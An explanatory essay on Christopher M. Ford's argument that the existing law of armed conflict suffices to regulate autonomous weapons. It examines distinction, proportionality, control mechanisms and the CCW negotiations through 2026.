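# Christopher M. Ford on autonomous weapons and the law of targeting

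## Who is Christopher M. Ford, and what is his position?

Christopher M. Ford is a US Army lawyer who has written on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and engage targets without further human involvement. The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, governs how any weapon may be used in war. In his 2017 *South Carolina Law Review* article, *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, Ford argues that the existing law is adequate. He thinks lawyers should judge each weapon by its own abilities and by how and where a force uses it.

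Ford was a lieutenant colonel when the article appeared. He researched it as a military professor at the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, part of the US Naval War College. In his author's note, he thanks military research agencies and laboratories, as well as Human Rights Watch, whose call for a ban he argues against. He says the views are his own and not those of the Defense Department.

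Ford had already taken part in diplomacy on autonomous weapons. In April 2016 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, held their third informal meeting of experts on the subject in Geneva. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists Ford among the contributors. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), he spoke on 13 April about best practices for weapons reviews, the legal and technical examinations of new weapons before use. His advice included questions for reviewers to ask about autonomy and testing.

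A week later, Ford and Chris Jenks, who also spoke at the meeting, published an account of it in Just Security, *The International Discussion Continues* (2016). They found states still divided or vague on definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews. An observer had picked out the same four issues after the first such meeting in 2014, and Ford's 2017 article deals with all of them.

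Searches for Christopher M. Ford's work also turn up Christopher A. Ford, a different man who was an Assistant Secretary of State and wrote *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020).

### The three targeting rules

Ford bases his argument on three rules from Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. To see how they work in an ordinary attack, suppose an artillery commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot at the edge of a town, with a row of houses nearby.

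The first principle is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The depot meets that definition because it holds shells. The houses do not, so the commander may not aim at them, even if frightening the town would be useful.

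People in the houses may still die when the depot blows up, so the commander has to apply proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage. A full depot that supplies tomorrow's assault can justify more risk to the houses than a nearly empty one, but the treaty gives no formula for deciding how much harm is excessive.

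Article 57 adds precautions in attack. The commander must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify that the building is a depot. He must choose means and timing that limit civilian harm, perhaps by using guided shells or firing when the residents are out. He must warn civilians if circumstances permit. If an observer reports that soldiers have emptied the building and families are sheltering there, he must call off the attack.

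The United States never joined Additional Protocol I, but Ford uses it because, like most military lawyers, he thinks its targeting rules reflect customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. For the same reason, he applies the same rules to civil wars as to wars between states.

### Four functions, four levels

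In the depot example, a person does all the looking, weighing and stopping. Ford first asks which of these tasks a machine would take over, and then whether it could do so lawfully.

Ford finds the usual definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement, too blunt. He asks whether a weapon programmed to choose between two targets has selected anything, and whether the answer changes if there are 500. Aegis, a naval combat system, can run with a human making the decision to fire. But it picks the targets and supplies all the data behind that decision, so the operator may be adding judgment or may only be pressing a button. Separating "automated" from "autonomous" machines doesn't help much either. The one workable difference Ford sees is predictability. Engineers can foresee each step of an automated system, while with an autonomous one they may foresee the overall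 result, such as a destroyed tank, but not the steps that lead to it.

Ford breaks the weapon's work into four functions: observe, orient, decide and act. The scheme comes from the strategist John Boyd, who used it to describe decision-making in general. The Air Force Research Laboratory had already combined it with a scale of autonomy, and Ford's version of that scale has four levels.

| Level | Ford's examples | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
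|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no automation | M114 howitzer | Human directs the gathering of data | Human analyzes, with computer help | Human ranks targets and picks time and place | Computer executes on human command |
| II: automated in many functions | Cruise missiles, Paladin artillery, Abrams tank | Computer gathers data at human direction | Computer analyzes by preset criteria, with human input | Computer ranks targets, human approves | Computer suggests, then executes after approval |
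| III: largely automated | Phalanx, Patriot in automatic mode, Harpy | Computer gathers data by preset criteria | Computer analyzes with no human input at the time | Computer ranks and chooses within preset limits | Computer executes within preset limits |
| IV: fully automated | None yet | Computer gathers data without direction | Analysis is unseen and unpredictable | Targeting is unseen and unpredictable | Time and place may be unpredictable |

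Phalanx and Patriot shoot down incoming missiles, Phalanx from ships, and Harpy, an Israeli weapon, attacks radars. All three already pick targets and fire without anyone approving the shot. Yet in Wareham's record of the 2016 meeting, sixteen states affirmed that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. This is mostly because of how they defined the term. The British delegation, for instance, kept it for machines able to understand a commander's intent, and said that existing highly automated weapons had no place in the discussion.

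The step from level III to level IV matters most for the law. A Phalanx can fire without anyone's approval, but only within limits that people set beforehand, and Ford describes its behavior as generally predictable. A level IV machine is no longer predictable and reports nothing to a human controller. One weakness of the table is that it gives each weapon a single level, even though Ford separated the functions because one system can be highly autonomous in observing and hardly autonomous in acting.

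### Why he calls it the wrong question

Ford argues that opponents' concerns about autonomous weapons arise only in the functions of deciding and acting, and only at levels III and IV. The Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance aircraft, can navigate and refuel by itself without raising any issue under the law of armed conflict.

Where and when an autonomous weapon is used matters as much as the weapon itself. If a highly autonomous weapon operates only in a remote desert, or switches on for a fraction of a second when no civilians are nearby, proportionality may never come into play. Ford also imagines a weapon that a force aims at a particular building and that shuts itself down if it detects civilians. He compares it to an artillery shell that can turn itself off, and holds that such a feature can only improve compliance. That seems true only if the commander would have fired anyway.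 If trusting the detector leads him to attack a building he would otherwise have left alone, he endangers any civilians it misses.

Still, the examples support Ford's conclusion that autonomy is better understood as a capability built from several technologies than as a single technology. He prefers the term "autonomy enabled weapons" for that reason. He calls whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law "fundamentally the wrong question", because any answer would have to cover every such weapon in every setting in advance, but a lawyer can answer it for one system in one kind of use.

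### Is existing law enough?

Ford states his thesis more strongly in some places than in others. His broadest claim is that the current framework is sufficient to regulate the new technology. Elsewhere he limits the claim to "most types" of weapons that use autonomy, or to systems that existed in 2017 or were likely in the near future. His reasoning supports only the narrower versions, since by his own account no level IV weapon existed to examine.

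"Adequate to regulate" also does not mean that the weapons comply with the rules. Rules that forbid a system in a crowded city but allow it at sea still regulate it. Ford describes four control mechanisms a force can use to keep a weapon within the rules, but his basic claim is only that the rules can be used to decide whether a given use is lawful.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had already reached a similar view in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), which Ford cites. They conceded that autonomous weapons bring special risks but called an outright ban misguided. They pointed out that artillery and missiles can also malfunction or be misused, and that nobody treats those weapons as illegal in themselves. They also expected some benefit to civilians, since a machine does not fire out of panic or revenge.

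Ford sorts the opposing arguments into three: that the rules call for inherently human judgments, that the technology is not good enough, and that the law has gaps. Human Rights Watch has made versions of all three. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, quote the group's position that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards". This claim covers every fully autonomous weapon, and Ford's reply counters it directly. The claim is hard to apply to a weapon that targets only radars in an empty desert.

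His reply is much weaker against the case that Human Rights Watch (2014) put to the CCW parties. It argued that existing law does not suffice because a new treaty should cover development and production as well as use. It added that a ban would be clearer and therefore easier to enforce, and that only a ban would stigmatize the weapon. One can accept everything Ford says about judging systems one at a time and still think a flat prohibition would protect more people, because states will judge their own weapons, mostly in private. Human Rights Watch noted that many states conduct no weapons reviews and that few, if any, conduct them transparently.

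The same doubt came up at the session where Ford spoke. Wareham records that China saw value in the reviews but pointed to their deficiencies as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms", and that India asked how often any state had rejected a weapon. Ford and Jenks, writing in Just Security, list fourteen states that endorsed reviews as critical to lawful use, with China and India as the exceptions. So most governments that addressed the point agreed with Ford. But India's question was a good one, because a case-by-case approach is weaker if states rarely reject weapons.

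### Where states stand

In 2016 fourteen states supported a preemptive ban. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey told the Geneva meeting that existing law was sufficient, and France thought it premature to discuss a ban. The meeting recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Ford and Jenks reported that the Russian delegation warned it might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion.

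Ten years later, that warning describes the outcome fairly well. The expert group worked on a draft text at its 2026 sessions, which the United Nations' record of the group's *6th Meeting* (2026) dates to 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the drafters to restore a deleted passage under which states would ensure that a weapon's effects are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. That passage would have most affected weapons at Ford's level IV, whose behavior is unpredictable.

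The draft then went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument at the conference's mid-point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text.

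Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text was weakened. His account may be influenced by his work for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had a heavily qualified sentence under which the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Ford and Human Rights Watch disagree over the same question of whether existing law is enough. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

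On 21 November, the conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

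For now, autonomous weapons fall under the general rules that Ford wrote about, and the CCW is unlikely to change that before 2028. Løvold thinks states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, and there is precedent. Wareham recounts that after the CCW failed to deal adequately with landmines and cluster munitions, Canada and Norway led separate processes that produced the treaties of 1997 and 2008. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the governments that resisted the word "negotiate" in Geneva could stay out.

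## Can an autonomous weapon tell lawful targets from civilians?

According to Ford, some autonomous weapons can tell lawful targets from civilians in some places, depending on how sophisticated the weapon is and how complicated its surroundings are. A crude weapon may be lawful at sea while a much better one is unlawful in a city. The most autonomous weapons in service in 2017 worked in uncluttered places against targets that are easy to identify, such as incoming missiles. Time also matters, because the longer a weapon stays out, the more likely the weather, the light or the people below are to change. The Global Hawk can fly for more than thirty hours.

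Ford begins with the easy cases of a remote desert and a weapon active for a fraction of a second. They are convincing, but mostly because a person has already established that no civilians are there.

The munition that switches itself off when it detects civilians can lower or raise the risk to them, depending on whether the commander would have attacked without it. In a hypothetical case, a family sleeps in a building three nights in ten, and the detector picks them up nine times out of ten. If the commander would have shelled the building anyway, the detector cuts the chance of hitting the family from 30% to 3%. If he attacks only because he trusts the detector, the chance rises from zero to 3%.

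### Objects

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Ford thinks a machine can assess nature and location fairly easily.

Objects that are military by nature include weapons, depots and headquarters. Engineers can program them into a weapon as targets, and a tank is unlikely to lose its status as a military objective. That is right as a matter of law, but sensors can misidentify objects. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of an armored vehicle. The military ethicist Nathan Wood points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that such a weapon can mistake construction or farm machinery for armor.

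Ford's example of an object that is military by location is a strategic bridge that gives enemy forces freedom of movement. He argues that changes on the battlefield do not alter its status. That conclusion seems hasty, because Article 52 also requires that destroying the object offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy has retreated far beyond the bridge and can't come back, destroying it may offer no such advantage, and it would then no longer be a military objective. A weapon given only the bridge's coordinates would still attack it.

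An object's purpose is its intended future use, which Ford expects autonomous weapons to have trouble identifying. He gives the example of reliable intelligence that the enemy is redirecting all its aluminum to military use. A very sophisticated weapon might infer this on its own by observing the stock moving to military installations, but Ford thought that unlikely with the technology of 2017. He expected people to supply the information before launch or in an update. Software has improved enormously since then, but better software still can't make up for intelligence the weapon hasn't been given.

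Use refers to the object's current function. A school with soldiers firing from its windows is easy to classify, but one that houses a military headquarters may look much like any other school from the air. The school also regains its protection when the soldiers leave, so the weapon must detect when military use ends as well as when it begins. Ford calls this a technical question. He says programmers can block a weapon from making this determination if it lacks the ability.

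### People

A uniformed soldier is the easiest human target to identify, because the law requires soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians. Members of organized armed groups are harder to identify, and lawyers disagree about whether a force may attack all of them or only those with a continuous combat function.

Hardest of all is the civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. Such a person wears no insignia and may be hiding what he is doing, which defeats people as well as machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a test that Ford describes as widely supported. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three requirements:

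- The harm likely to result from the act must reach a certain threshold.
- The act must cause that harm directly.
- The act must have a "belligerent nexus", meaning a connection to the fighting between the parties. A private feud would not count.

Civilians lose protection only "for such time" as they participate in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about how long that lasts. Suppose a woman buries a bomb at midnight, walks home and goes to sleep. The ICRC counts her preparations and her journeys to and from the spot as participation, so she regains protection once she has physically separated from the operation. Another view extends the period to cover anything causally connected to the act. The US holds that she remains a target until she has permanently stopped taking part, so a force may attack her in bed if she intends to lay another bomb next week. An engineer would have to choose one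 of these rules before writing any code for the weapon.

### The roadside bomb

Ford argues that telling lawful targets from civilians is a difficult but not insurmountable problem for an autonomous weapon. He describes a hypothetical weapon that watches a road with two sensors. First, a radar detects a person digging. Then a spectrograph, which identifies substances from the light they give off or scatter, checks for the chemical signature of explosives. If both readings are positive and nobody else is nearby, the weapon fires. If other people are nearby, it tracks the digger and waits until he is alone.

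The two sensors provide decent evidence of harm and causation but much less of the belligerent nexus. A villager digging up a bomb so that his family can use the road would set off both, and neither reading would show why he is digging.

Waiting protects bystanders, but the longer the weapon waits, the closer the digger comes to the moment when he regains protection. The ICRC says this moment depends on many situational factors that nobody can describe fully in the abstract. Ford admits such guidance is hard for soldiers to apply and even harder for programmers.

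He offers four control mechanisms for dealing with it.

| Mechanism | Applied to the roadside bomb | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | The weapon can itself determine, with reasonable certainty, when the digger has separated from the operation | Software that can apply a very contextual test |
| Restriction | The force limits the area, the duration or the type of target so that the question never arises | A task narrow enough to allow this |
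| Updates | People identify direct participants and send that information to the weapon | Good intelligence and a working data link |
| Human involvement | An operator controls or oversees the weapon, or a commander nearby can have one step in | A working link and time to intervene |

Restriction is the most dependable of these for the bomb case. A weapon that covers one stretch of road for an hour, and may fire only while the digging continues, does not have to determine when participation ends. But it will not attack a bomber who has finished and started walking home, even though the ICRC's guidance would still permit an attack on him. Restriction also does not protect the villager, who is still digging when the weapon fires.

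### Is a controlled weapon still autonomous?

Ford concedes that updates and human involvement could turn the weapon into "something other than autonomous", especially if the control is significant. This point deserves more discussion than the one sentence he gives it.

Ford expects most weapons to combine several mechanisms. In his example, a weapon works in a small area and engages only targets that an operator has provided from current intelligence. But the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, which Ford discusses, doesn't count a weapon as autonomous if a human operator has selected the individual targets, so his most reassuring example isn't an autonomous weapon under that definition. The example shows that a human can keep a weapon lawful by choosing its targets, which few of his opponents would deny.

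Updates damage his case less than human involvement does. A weapon that receives a fresh list of twenty tanks, and then picks which to hit and when, is still selecting among targets. Ford can also reply that the label doesn't matter, since the law regulates the attack, and he already rejects a sharp line between autonomous and other systems. That is a good answer for a lawyer advising a commander, but it is less useful to diplomats, who need a definition to settle which weapons a treaty covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a similar problem inside the Pentagon, where there is a push to put AI into weapons but no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

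If the enemy jams the data link, only the weapon's sophistication and restrictions on its use remain as ways to avoid attacking civilians. Armed forces have relied on such restrictions for decades, as with Phalanx. Sophistication depends on how well the software recognizes a target and what it does when the evidence is unclear.

### What the law says about doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when there is doubt whether they are contributing to military action.

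When Ford wrote, the United States denied that these rules were customary law. The December 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023 with new text under which commanders and other decision-makers must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, called this a "legal duty". The revision also added a section on taking feasible precautions to verify targets.

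The change affects practice less than its wording suggests. Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the Army on the law of war, welcomed it in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), but wrote that US forces already worked this way. He added that no serious commentator thinks customary law requires the presumption whenever there is any doubt at all. Still, under the manual, the mere fact that someone is a male of military age is too speculative to make him a target, so a program that relied on apparent age and sex would fail the Pentagon's standard.

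This passage does not appear to have been revised since. The Pentagon has cut back its work on protecting civilians, but the cuts do not change the legal presumption. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since gutting its civilian-protection program, and that the backlash may bring part of it back.

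### Turning doubt into a number

Ford draws on the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin to consider whether engineers can program a machine to take account of doubt. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the software that keeps a weapon's actions within predetermined limits. He suggested that uncertainty could be represented as a yes or no, as categories such as weak, medium and strong, or as a value on a continuous scale.

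The simplest governor would allow an attack only at 100% certainty that the target is lawful. A weapon with this governor would hardly ever fire, because sensors don't provide certainty. The law doesn't require it either. Ford takes the standard to be reasonable certainty, and he admits that nobody knows what this means mathematically.

Agreeing on a numerical threshold seems hard because the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, which varies with the situation. Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast jet. The infantryman can hear a wounded enemy screaming and may have to hold his fire, but the law does not expect the pilot, who can't hear the man, to recognize that he is out of the fight. A single threshold for every weapon and mission would ignore this difference. But engineers need a threshold to design to, so someone in the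 military has to choose one for each kind of use and be able to justify it.

Ford supposes that testers find the Harpy, the Israeli weapon that attacks radars, can tell military from civilian objects 98% of the time in dry, sunny weather. He argues that a commander cannot infer from this figure how the weapon will perform at night, in rain or in fog. Unlike a bullet, a weapon that depends on sophisticated sensors may work differently by day and by night.

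Even in perfect weather, a weapon with a low error rate can flag more civilian objects than military ones when civilian objects greatly outnumber military ones. Suppose, in an illustration that is not Ford's, that a weapon surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military, and misclassifies 2% of each kind. It correctly flags 98 military objects and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 98 of the 296 flagged objects, or about a third, are lawful targets.

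The result depends heavily on the setting. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, the same weapon would flag 4,900 military objects and 100 civilian ones, so 98% of the flagged objects would be lawful targets. For even 90% of flagged objects to be lawful targets in the first setting, the weapon could mistake only about one civilian object in 900 for a military one. This supports Ford's view that lawyers should judge a weapon together with its surroundings. A commander told only that a weapon is "98% accurate" cannot tell how likely a flagged object is to be a lawful target.

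The real Harpy would probably do better than the first example because it reacts only to radar signals. Houses and tractors don't emit them, so there are far fewer objects it might mistake for a target. It might still mistake civilian radar stations, which Wood lists among the objects that radar-seeking missiles may hit in error.

### Does distinction need judgment?

The legal scholar Elliot Winter (2020) argues in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* that better accuracy would not be enough, because distinction also requires judgment based on an awareness of the situation. He grants that machines may now surpass people at observation and recognition, but finds them much more limited in this kind of judgment. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons at the level of technology he was writing about would be unlawful.

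Wood replies to this kind of criticism that distinction governs attacks, not weapons. The law has never required a rifle or a bomb to distinguish anything. The person using the weapon must choose a target and a weapon suited to it. He also argues that many attacks require less judgment than the critics suppose. In a war between regular armies, much of the task is recognizing a tank or a uniform. Recognizing surrender need not involve guessing at hidden intentions, since the law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, for instance by laying down their arms and raising their hands.

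Wood concedes that when fighters look like civilians, it is practically impossible for soldiers or machines to tell them apart until fighting starts. He proposes holding fire until someone commits a hostile act, but admits that a lookout, or a person calling in mortar fire by phone, may never do anything a camera can recognize as hostile. A cautious program would treat both as civilians and not attack them. This keeps the attack lawful by avoiding the cases that need judgment, but a commander under mortar fire will be tempted to loosen the settings.

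Wood imagines an enemy command center in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside and an office building next door. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the command center. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood argues that using the drone doesn't violate the principle of distinction, since the commander has directed it at a military objective and the machine is not an agent capable of violating the principle. He thinks the law would require the commander to use the drone because it would kill fewer civilians than the bomb.

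Wood's argument is persuasive if we count only deaths, but it depends on the building being a lawful target in its own right, which lets Wood treat the dead cleaner as incidental harm. If the same drone patrols a street and shoots a man carrying a mop, the attack has hit no military objective. Wood could answer that that drone should not be used on a street, which is close to what Ford would say. Winter's conclusion is too broad, because a weapon such as Phalanx needs little judgment to shoot down missiles over open water. It is strongest for the lookout and the roadside digger, where recognition alone does not settle whether the person is a lawful target.

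### How good is target recognition now?

Ford cited a 2016 *New York Times* report that described an autonomous drone's "spooky ability to discern soldier from civilian" in US military tests. Wood, writing nine years after Ford, states that machines can already recognize enemy uniforms and that some existing platforms can recognize gestures of surrender. His sources for the claim about uniforms are a 2016 think-tank publication and Winter's 2020 article. The two sides therefore agree about recognition, but their evidence predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

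According to Wood, that war has seen broad use of increasingly autonomous systems. It has also made recognition harder, because both armies are short of equipment and use civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. Correctly identifying a civilian van therefore does very little to establish whether a weapon may attack it. To judge the risk, a commander would need error rates for the terrain, weather and traffic he faces, and Wood gives none for any weapon in the field.

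## Can an autonomous weapon judge whether civilian harm would be excessive?

Even a weapon that never mistook a civilian van for a military one could kill civilians near its target, and the rule of proportionality limits that harm. Ford describes the test as estimating the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage, then comparing the two. He thinks computers are well suited to estimating harm but much less suited to estimating advantage, and he says little about how a machine would compare them.

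### What "excessive" means

Ford points out that an attack violates the rule only if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and that the rule does not require an equitable balance between the two. Harm cannot be subtracted from advantage, because lives and destroyed tanks have no common unit. Schmitt and Thurnher add that comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of dead enemy soldiers doesn't show whether the harm is excessive.

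The advantage must be "substantial and relatively close", in the words of a commentary that Ford quotes. It need not be immediate, but a remote benefit at some unknown time does not count.

Ford takes the standard from the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The outcome alone therefore doesn't decide whether an attacker broke the rule. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. He has not broken the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive.

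The Galić standard helps Ford because it does not require perfect foresight. But he goes straight from asking what makes a person "reasonably well-informed" to describing data that a computer can process. A computer may have detailed data about the buildings around a target without being able to judge reasonably how many deaths would be too many.

### Estimating civilian harm

US targeting doctrine bases estimates of civilian harm on test data, probability, past observations and modeling. Ford argues that this suits computers, which can process large amounts of data on the destructive effects of weapons, the strength of nearby buildings and the past presence of civilians. He concludes that this part of the proportionality test is unlikely to pose significant problems for autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that engineers could program such an analysis. They also note that in US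 practice the estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that this officer must still judge whether the attack is proportionate.

Ford's argument is more convincing for blast effects and building strength, which change slowly, than for the number of civilians in a building, which can change in an afternoon.

In March 2016 the Dutch air force bombed a building at the University of Mosul in Iraq, relying on American intelligence that members of ISIS were living there with their families. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, the Dutch defense ministry later found that the estimate of civilian harm was seven weeks old at the time of the strike. The ISIS members had apparently left, and two families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. The strike killed seven civilians. Coalition rules had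 permitted an even longer gap between the last intelligence update and the attack.

An American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that the US military used outdated targeting data. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but by 2016 a fence separated the two, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The article points out that an officer who believed it was an unoccupied military building might have expected minimal civilian harm and found the attack proportionate. Better blast modeling would not have corrected that estimate, because the mistake was about how the building was being used.

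How much AI contributed at Minab is less clear. In March, officials called an AI error unlikely. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Members of Congress had demanded the review's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released the review.

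People approved both strikes, and neither involved a weapon that picked its own target. An autonomous weapon might have done better. A drone circling over Minab with a camera on a school morning could have seen children whom the targeting file did not mention. This is a better argument for autonomy than Ford's, which relies on stored data. But overhead cameras miss people indoors and under rubble. An internal US review found that damage assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them.

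These omissions also affect the data used for future estimates. US Central Command still rates the report of civilian deaths in Mosul "non-credible", so a program trained on its verdicts would learn that the strike killed no civilians. According to The Intercept (2026), the records database that the Pentagon scrapped could have helped verify reports of civilian harm. Without reliable records of the harm past strikes caused, nobody can tell whether a computer's estimates are accurate.

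The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Damage to a power station, for instance, can endanger patients in a hospital miles away. The ICRC also describes a problem peculiar to autonomous weapons: the user does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, so he cannot estimate the harm of any particular strike when activating the weapon. The ICRC concludes that he must make sure every possible strike would comply with the law, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Ford's answer would be to let a sophisticated weapon make the estimate just before it fires, which could work where its sensors can detect who is there.

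### Why military advantage is harder

To estimate military advantage, an attacker has to understand what the target contributes to the enemy at that moment and what destroying it would achieve. Ford gives the example of an unarmed bridging vehicle, which lays a temporary bridge for other vehicles. Destroying one such vehicle on a large battlefield would usually bring little advantage, but it could bring a great deal if hundreds of enemy vehicles were about to advance across its bridge.

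The bridging vehicle looks the same in both cases, so a weapon could recognize it perfectly and still be unable to judge its military value. Autonomy makes this problem worse because it can lengthen the time between activation and attack, and the value may change during that time.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) tries to model such changes. In its scenario, a simulated human operator and an AI adviser spend an hour weighing the suppression of an enemy network against outages on civilian fiber lines. They can reach a lawful balance at first, but under high uncertainty the calculated advantage falls below zero while the expected harm stays high. The fall comes partly from the designers' decision to tie advantage to the authority delegated within the team. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about real operations, though it shows how much a calculated advantage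 can depend on its designers' assumptions.

Marco Sassóli, a professor of international law in Geneva, raises the objection that Ford takes most seriously here. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Sassóli wrote that his first feeling about autonomous weapons was hope, because a robot cannot hate or fear, and because a designer in a peaceful workplace seems more likely to follow the law than a soldier under fire. But he thought proportionality provided the most serious legal argument against leaving weapons fully autonomous for considerable periods. In a passage that Ford quotes, he says such weapons could not apply the rule unless "constantly updated about military operations and plans".

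A target's value depends partly on the attacker's plans. An enemy fuel truck's value, for example, depends partly on whether the attacker's own side will assault that sector tomorrow. The weapon's sensors cannot detect such plans, so someone would have to load them into the weapon, and the enemy could then recover them from the wreckage.

Ford calls the objection insightful and accepts that a weapon left autonomous for a long time will probably need updates, but he denies that the updates must be constant. He says an enemy headquarters will probably keep a fairly steady value throughout a battle, so a force could send an autonomous weapon against it without significant concerns about proportionality.

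This reply works for a battle but not for a long campaign, which was Sassóli's concern. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban as Ford does, use almost the same target to show how advantage changes. In their example, an attack on a command facility would kill five civilians, and it would bring more advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. A weapon launched in the first week with permission to accept five deaths should therefore no longer have that permission by the last week.

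### Three battalions of tanks

Ford works through a harder case, in which an enemy has three battalions, A, B and C, of 58 tanks each. The commander makes the destruction of battalion A the main effort, so a tank in A is worth more than a tank in B or C. Three autonomous weapons, one targeting each battalion, start with these values programmed in. Ford says each surviving tank becomes more valuable as the total number of tanks falls. The weapon hunting battalion A therefore needs data on losses in the other two.

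Ford does not quantify the change, but an illustration, which is not his, shows how large it could be. At the start, one tank is 1/174 of the enemy force, or about 0.6%. Once battalions B and C are gone, it is 1/58, or about 1.7%, three times as much. If the main effort makes each tank in A worth twice as much as the others from the start, its share only doubles, from 1/116 to 1/58.

The control mechanisms from the roadside-bomb case would handle the change in different ways:

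- **Sophistication:** The three weapons share their counts, or observe losses across the battlefield, and recalculate the value of a tank themselves.
- **Restriction:** The weapon destroys five tanks and returns. If nothing else changes in the meantime, a tank's share rises only from 1/174 to 1/169, or by about 3%.
- **Updates:** Operators tell the weapon hunting battalion A how many tanks remain in B and C.
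- **Human involvement:** An operator who follows the wider battle controls or oversees the weapon and takes the losses into account.

The five-tank limit is less reliable than it looks because it restricts only one weapon. Other forces could destroy battalions B and C while the weapon is still searching for its third tank. A short time limit deals with this problem better.

But the weapon in this example would not break the law by missing the update, because proportionality never requires anyone to attack. If it still values a tank at 1/174 when the true figure is 1/58, it will hold fire near civilians in some cases where an attack would be lawful, and the commander may lose a battle as a result.

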